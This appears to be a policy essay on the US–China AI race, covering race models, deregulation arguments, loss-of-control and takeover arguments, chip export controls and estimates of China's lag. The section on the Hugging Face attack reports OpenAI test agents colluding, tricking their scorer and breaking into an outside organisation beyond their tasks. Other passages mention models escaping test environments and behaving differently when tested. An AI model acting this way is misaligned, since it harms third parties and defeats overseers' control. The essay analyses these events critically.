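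Enmity depends partly on what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the original model. A team that will receive some of the winner's profits has less reason to fear losing.

Another group of models, by Robert Trager and several colleagues, concerns what happens when someone discovers a better safety technique. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains one of them. A company can use the technique to make its planned system safer, or to build a more powerful and riskier system and end up with about as much risk as before. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive less carefully, but they usually keep most of the safety benefit, whereas competition can push AI companies to give up all the safety they would have gained from the technique.

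According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety technique is sure to help if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they cannot trade the extra safety for more performance. So a small improvement may do the most good among companies that care least about safety. In some versions of the group's model, a breakthrough increases the total risk, but the group considers this very unlikely in practice.

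The trailing side's distance from the leader also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A more capable and very hostile state takes the risk while still behind. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up. This complicates the case for a long lead, because a rival may pass through a dangerous period when it is behind but still trying to win.

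A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general taste for risk didn't explain the pattern. The players weren't running companies or governments, but the result fits the idea that competition can make ordinary people reckless.

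### Races in which developers can respond

Most real developers can see roughly what their rivals are doing and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

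When the danger is low, the firms race. When it's high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms can slow to a safe speed out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible, so two firms can get stuck in a race that both would be better off leaving.

Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they kept pace with safety. Both would do better by slowing down if racing carried a risk equivalent to a steady disaster rate of more than 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everybody else would slow down sooner.

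In this model, hidden progress is bad for safety. A firm that can keep its best system secret before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon mutual restraint. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals could increase the danger. The two results are compatible. In a single race, information shows a developer how close its rival is, but in a continuing race the developer can also use it to check that the rival is holding back. Openness is therefore most useful when companies are already showing some restraint.

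Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much speed competition might add. In the paper's model, three companies divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety as they race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they compete freely, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

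These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to put half their compute into research. If he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, competition for the commercial prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. In some other versions, such as one with a much shorter race, the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed.

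Gan's model is more useful for comparing policies than for its absolute numbers. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than if every company followed the same rule. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without slowing the race, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because safety knowledge in the model needs time as well as money.

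Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its discoveries immediately, because in this ideal case nobody could gain an advantage. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a gap of zero means no safety at all, because even a tiny advantage wins the whole race. Real companies release some of their work late and keep some of it private, and rivals abroad can use what they publish.

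### Competition as an argument against regulation

Theoretical models can show how competition might lead developers to take less care, but evidence is needed to establish whether it has. The strongest evidence is about what politicians and companies have said.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the prevailing belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He gives many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without what he called European-style regulations. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. Its supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine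 national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

Anthropic used similar language in its own submission, where it supported strengthening "America's dominance" in AI and urged officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Abiri reads all this as a strategy that suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like a simple story.

Abiri finds a milder version in China. Beijing's 2023 rules for generative AI kept the draft's content controls and security assessments but dropped its requirement that companies get a licence in advance. He infers that competition contributed to this change, but acknowledges that Chinese policymaking is opaque and the evidence is circumstantial.

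Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to gain a lead in AI, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation really slows innovation, and going faster makes the country safer overall. He disputes the first condition, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

His evidence on innovation is weaker because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. Testing a frontier model can take weeks, and a competitor may release its own in that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives delayed releases as an example of how careful companies can lose customers to less careful ones.

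Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons harder to control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that if officials lower safety standards to adopt AI faster, they may put unreliable and easily exploited systems into military and critical infrastructure, and so help the rival they were worried about. Neither argument applies to every rule, since a badly designed law could slow American companies without making anyone safer.

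American leaders were still citing competition with China in September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States couldn't have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold companies accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) summarised both remarks from Reuters reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

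The Chinese commentators in that article distrusted the people asking for a slowdown as well. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", which is a fair description of the incentive in Gan's model. Qi also presents American policy as a plan to contain China, which is Beijing's usual position.

Competition gives opponents of regulation an effective argument, but it's harder to show that competition causes deregulation. A politician who dislikes regulation might have opposed the same rules even if China had no AI industry, and companies wanted freedom from oversight well before this race. Still, an argument can change the outcome even if the people making it have other motives. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that race dynamics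 contributed directly to lobbying for deregulation.

The greatest danger may come from officials who sincerely believe the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the 2013 model, such a government would have an *e* close to 1. Such a race would also encourage secrecy, so voters might not know what risk their government had accepted.

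### Warnings set aside at OpenAI

The most direct evidence about a company comes from OpenAI. Months before its agents attacked outside organisations in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which The Straits Times republished. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of their report, including the workers' statement that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

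The reporters saw the messages, so the account doesn't rest only on the memory of unhappy employees. OpenAI's own technical report supports part of it. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), weeks before the attack the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, according to Yang Liang's summary of the Times report for the Chinese site DoNews (2026). He also said OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its research. Yang also reports that Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, thought OpenAI had cared more about beating competitors than about securing its infrastructure.

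This is good evidence that the executives put a deadline ahead of a warning. It's weaker evidence about what caused the deadline, since companies without close competitors also set release dates and sometimes ignore their staff. But having a rival does make a missed date more damaging. The pressure in the emails was to release a product on time, and nothing in the reported exchange concerns China, so a larger American lead over China might not have changed the executives' answer.

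### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals copy it to avoid losing employees, customers or reputation. Safety techniques can spread the same way once a company publishes them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

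His main evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits told him they had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

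If he's right, the 2013 model is partly wrong to assume that safety always subtracts from a team's score, because a reputation for safety can attract skilled people and make a product easier to sell. For example, a business that wants to give an AI agent access to its files has reason to prefer an agent that does what it's told. The formula would apply only to precautions that lower a team's score more than they raise it.

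But those precautions may matter most. Customers can notice that a model is reliable, and job candidates can read a published safety policy. Neither can easily see how well a company monitors a model before release, which is what worried the two OpenAI employees. Few customers will pay extra for a six-month delay that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely for everyone.

Amodei is describing his own company's founding strategy, and he doesn't count the practices that rivals copied or dropped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some outside support. It finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but also that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. The use of outside evaluators may be a recent example of a practice that rivals copied. Anthropic committed itself to working with them, and six companies then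 signed an accord at the White House that also calls for them, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. However, the signing followed a series of safety failures across the industry, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for it.

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits a problem with his own strategy: leading gives a company more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In terms of the 2013 model, a careful company that catches up with the front-runner shrinks *D* and leaves both companies less room for caution. To improve safety overall, its good example has to add more safety than the extra competition removes. Amodei believes it has, but he measures neither effect.

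## Whether the winner of a race would control what it built

In the race models, the winner's AI works if the winner took enough precautions, which assumes somebody knows what precautions would be enough. Several critics of racing doubt that anyone does, at least for the systems most worth racing for. They think the winner could possess such a system without having technical control of it, and that being a democracy wouldn't help.

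### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark's essay against Amodei's entente, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), depends on his forecast that AGI will arrive, whether soon or late, before anyone works out how to align or control it. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because nobody would control the AGI. A month later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Tegmark called that a suicide race too in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

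His evidence is mostly about the state of the research. Companies spent much less on control than on capability. Most alignment work trained models not to say harmful things, which may leave whatever goals they have unchanged. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and in 2024 there was little research on controlling such hybrids. This was good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a solution would come too late.

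Tegmark would rather have tool AI, meaning "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Companies could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Makers of AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that they could control it. He compares this to the rules for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose chance of meltdown must be below 0.0001 percent per year. The rules would also cover development, since an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone sold it. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, because neither government wants a machine to overthrow it.

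That last step holds only if both governments share his forecast. A government that thought AGI had a fair chance of working could enforce strict standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military.

The definition of tool AI is also a problem because people disagree about one of its criteria, controllability. A program that predicts protein shapes is clearly a tool, and an agent that writes software alone for hours might be one if someone could show that it was controllable. Engineers can run many jet engines under known loads and count the failures, but nobody has a comparable way to get a one-in-a-million figure for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. Tegmark's standard, if applied strictly, would probably take many of the leading AI products of 2026 off the market. He thought AGI would add little to what tools could already do, so little would be lost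 by waiting, but companies that sell general-purpose agents, and their customers, are unlikely to agree.

### Strong enough to win, strong enough to escape

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from what supporters of a race believe, above all that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would have to be true if those beliefs were correct. They do not forecast whether the winner would succeed in controlling the superintelligence.

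A system that can defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power can also defeat the country that built it. Nuclear weapons could destroy their owner too, but they don't act by themselves, whereas superintelligence would be useful to a military partly because it could act without human direction.

Katzke and Futerman then argue that a decisive system would be harder to control:

1. Rival countries will have advanced AI as well, so the winner's system has to beat that AI along with ordinary armies.
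2. If capabilities improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or intervene. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a very fast jump, perhaps because AI has started to improve itself.
3. A fast jump leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old methods may not work on a system that is suddenly much stronger.

The point about severity is hard to dispute. The numbered argument gives a reason to think that losing control is more likely if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't, but both probabilities could still be low. A system that could escape might be aligned well enough not to try. Katzke and Futerman say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end their discussion by calling the probability "high".

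The argument also applies only to people who want decisive superiority. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months partly to protect computer networks and shape international rules, neither of which requires a sudden jump. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

They also dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. If racing is as dangerous as they think, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The payoffs below follow Katzke and Futerman's example, with your own country's number first:

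| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **You race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that your rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 to each side instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two. So the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

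The incentive to race depends on what governments believe about control. A president who is confident that American engineers can control superintelligence will prefer to race alone, and is then in a prisoner's dilemma even if that confidence is misplaced.

### Why safety research needs the ability to stop

People who want to race often say that alignment research will make the resulting AGI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that much of this research is useful only to a developer who can stop.

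Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, offers a simple model. A developer's *safety range* is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its *capability frontier* is the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. It uses tests and forecasts to learn when the frontier is about to leave the range, and then it has to stop until safety research catches up. If competition keeps it from stopping, it learns only that it is about to do something dangerous.

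Much safety research consists of such tests, including evaluations of dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals. A race would make these tests less valuable even if nobody cut the safety budget.

Supporters of racing can reasonably answer some of these concerns by arguing that slowing AI down also slows alignment research, because researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that slower development still produces each generation of models and gives researchers longer to work with it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each model before a stronger one replaces it. Automated researchers could make up for the lost time by working faster, but a company in a close race would be tempted to assign most of them to capabilities.

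Alignment wouldn't remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- a misaligned AI takes over;
- people misuse an aligned one;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller disruptions adds up to a general collapse;
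- competition leads people to hand more and more power to AI systems until they can't take it back.

Solving alignment deals fully with only the first of these, and perhaps only temporarily. Even if the first AGI did what its makers wanted, a later, stronger one might not, so the winner would have to solve alignment again for each new generation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think winning the race may bring less of an advantage than it seems. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rapid self-improvement could open up the larger gap, but it would also give developers the least time to check what they were building. And if the AI stops obeying the country that built it, that country has no decisive advantage.

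They put these points into a table of payoffs, which supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because of their doubts about the prize. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

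A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so racing alone should be worth less than 3. This small change repairs the argument, because any value between 1 and 3 gives the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### Whether a lead would be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner hoped that a country with a comfortable lead would use some of it for alignment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask why we should expect the winning government to do that. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. It announced that it wanted "global AI dominance", and its staff cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI. The record since then is more mixed, because the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 calls for outside evaluators.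 But their general point still holds, because a government with a lead can decide not to use the extra time for alignment.

They add that governments will want AI that advances their own power, which could mean deliberately building systems that are good at gaining power. A misaligned system of this kind would be more dangerous than one built to cure diseases. Early success could also make people careless. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which governments treat as permanent because it hasn't failed yet.

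More hopefully, no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so whoever discovers a good alignment technique has reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that a company with a working plan for controlling AGI should likewise want its competitors to have the plan, in case one of them wins.

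Sharing a technique that makes AI obey its owner has a drawback that sharing nuclear locks didn't, because it would also help a dictator control his AI. Whether sharing would be an improvement depends on how much worse losing control of AI would be than a dictatorship with reliable AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent has to break into a practice program in a particular way and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. It mistakenly gave many of them impossible exercises.

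METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had started communicating and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of them worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group.

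About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had not asked the agents to do this. They were trying to get a passing score, and breaking into another organisation's computers looked useful for that. They didn't need a desire for power to cause trouble. Alignment researchers have long worried about this pattern, because access and resources help with almost any goal.

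However, these agents had instructions to hack something, and many had no legitimate way to succeed, so the test made this behaviour more likely than an ordinary office task would. Activity also declined after many of the runs ended on 12 July. The attack was a serious failure of technical control, but the agents were far from unstoppable.

The numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read most of the records. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot"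 and thought it might be the last one we get.

### Is technical control improving?

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

There is also evidence that alignment training partly works. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. On one test, where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. The training and the test were quite different, so the model had apparently learned something general. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but no better on separate audits. Anthropic was studying its own models and has an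 interest in good news, but it also reported this second, less favourable result.

These findings can both be true. A company could get better at training good behaviour while finding it harder to notice the remaining bad behaviour. That would make it harder for a government to decide whether a system was safe to use. No experiment has yet tested the claim that matters most to Tegmark, which is about systems far more capable than the people overseeing them.

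Researchers disagreed widely about this before the latest evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Many people who favour a democratic lead accept that AI could take over, but they are more optimistic than Tegmark about preventing it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

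Suppose a democracy can either race or slow down. If it races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and the winner, whoever it is, has a 30 percent chance of losing control of what it built. If it slows down, its chance of finishing first falls to 60 percent and the winner's chance of losing control falls to 10 percent.

Count a democratic success as 1 and a loss of control as 0. Call the value of an authoritarian success *a*. The scores are then:

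- racing: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*a*) = 0.56 + 0.14*a*
- slowing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*a*) = 0.54 + 0.36*a*

| Value of an authoritarian success (*a*) | Racing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.588 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Slowing is better if *a* is more than about 0.09. It makes a democratic success slightly less likely (54 percent instead of 56), but it mostly turns losses of control into authoritarian successes. Someone who considers those two outcomes equally bad should therefore race, but anyone who thinks an authoritarian success is even a fifth as good as a democratic one should slow down.

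People have long disagreed about *a*, though not by that name. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a negative *a*. Katzke and Futerman quote the opposite view from the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictatorship that never ends is a reason for a low *a*. Someone who expects even bad governments to change eventually will choose a higher one, because human extinction can't be reversed.

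The result also depends on the other numbers. If racing carried a 20 percent chance of losing control instead of 30, slowing would be better only if *a* were above 0.5. So two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions if one trusts alignment research more than the other.

### If the rival races anyway

A common reply to all these critics is that stopping won't help if China continues. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply succeeds. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China can control it. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10 percent risk to avoid the 20 percent one.

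In the invented example above, slowing down makes the winner more careful even if the winner is the rival. Suppose instead that the rival races regardless, so that its own chance of losing control stays at 30 percent. Slowing down then scores 0.54 + 0.28*a*, which beats racing if *a* is above 0.14, only slightly higher than the earlier threshold. But slowing down against such a rival may also lose more of the lead. If the democracy's chance of finishing first fell to 50 percent, *a* would have to be above 0.52.

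So whether a reckless rival justifies building AGI first depends a lot on how much of the lead the precautions use up. If Tegmark is right that nobody can yet control AGI, a reckless rival is no reason to build it, though it may be a reason to try to stop the rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and think that starting to race makes the rival more likely to race too, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about how Beijing would respond to American restraint. Chinese companies might also keep racing for commercial reasons, whatever Washington did.

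### Building it in confinement first

Another reply is that building a dangerous system and releasing it are separate decisions. A careful laboratory could build AGI in a sealed environment, find out how dangerous it is, try different methods of control, and release it only if they worked. The country would then want to build AGI first so that it could learn about the danger before less careful people did. If the system proved uncontrollable, the results might persuade rivals to stop.

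This is a serious objection to the phrase "suicide race", which implies that reaching AGI is itself fatal. Good developers also do something similar now on a smaller scale.

However, the Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on it, because the attack happened during a test, among agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Better engineering could fix those faults, and a state project might take much more care than OpenAI did, but a more capable system would also be better at finding any that remained. Passing the tests might be only weak evidence that a system is under control, since frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

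Confinement also takes time, which a country in a close race doesn't have. The OpenAI executives who received warnings about monitoring during tests were worried about a product launch, and a government that feared losing a war would be under more pressure than they were. If it wanted the military advantage that justified the race, it would eventually have to end the confinement and connect the system to real weapons and networks.

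## How a lead is kept, and how rivals may respond

A country can keep a lead by advancing faster than its rivals or by slowing them down. The United States tries to do both, and its main tool for slowing China down is control over chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but lack compute and the money to pay for it.

### From chips to capability

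A developer with more chips can train a larger model or train it for longer, and Anthropic says most of the improvement in AI has historically come from this. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, and a finished model uses them for every answer it gives. Because AI now does part of the research, a company with spare compute can run AI systems that look for better methods. Anthropic doubts that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, because finding better methods also takes chips.

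Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, which still need foreign servicing. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor to reduce delays in supplying data, and China can't yet produce this memory at scale.

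Anthropic cites an outside analysis of company roadmaps, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These percentages can fall even if Huawei makes more chips every year, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. They also exclude the American chips that Chinese developers use. More broadly, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

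### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses American exports, began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the chip rules to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this extension still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

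The United States has sometimes loosened its export controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved customers in China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then began to judge each application separately instead of presuming it would refuse. Under BIS's requirements, buyers had to screen remote users, and an outside laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

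### Smuggling and renting

Some chips reach China illegally. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips.

Renting chips abroad was easier, and US export controls didn't forbid it. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

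In November 2026, US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

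BIS issued a rule on remote access the following week, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule covers "super intelligence (SI) chips" (BIS, 2026), where "super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule in detail.

The rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It also applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used older chip, scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly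 750 H100s, while developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because BIS counts those together. They also need a licence if they buy chips for other customers and later rent them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers.

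The rule formally closes a large gap, but its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can identify the real customers behind shell companies. It also depends on trade diplomacy. On the day the government announced the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

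### Distillation

Chinese companies can also copy abilities from American models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work that went into the original. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done it with American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

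Anthropic is both an alleged victim of distillation and a competitor, but Chinese sources also support its account. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories used distillation as a shortcut, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it the "back door" they depend on.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming disputes that Chinese progress is all distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese companies released little of note for two months, which some people took as proof that the Chinese companies had been copying. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better than its predecessor. Moonshot had already credited the earlier model's gains to its own new designs, including changes to how the model handles long texts and how it is trained. The new release is good evidence that Chinese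 companies can improve without unlimited access to American models. It doesn't show how much distillation had helped them before, or that the new defences stopped it.

### How large the lead is

The available figures range from about three months to two years:

- **General ability, December 2026:** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind.
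- **General ability, average since January 2026:** Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind.
- **Cybersecurity, July 2026:** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months.
- **Cybersecurity, October 2026:** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
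- **Forecast for 2028:** Anthropic expects American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones if the United States tightens its policies.

The first four figures compare an open-weight model with the closed models that matched it earlier. Raschka, for example, looks for the first day a publicly available closed model had a score at least as high. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day, then shrinks suddenly when someone releases a better open model.

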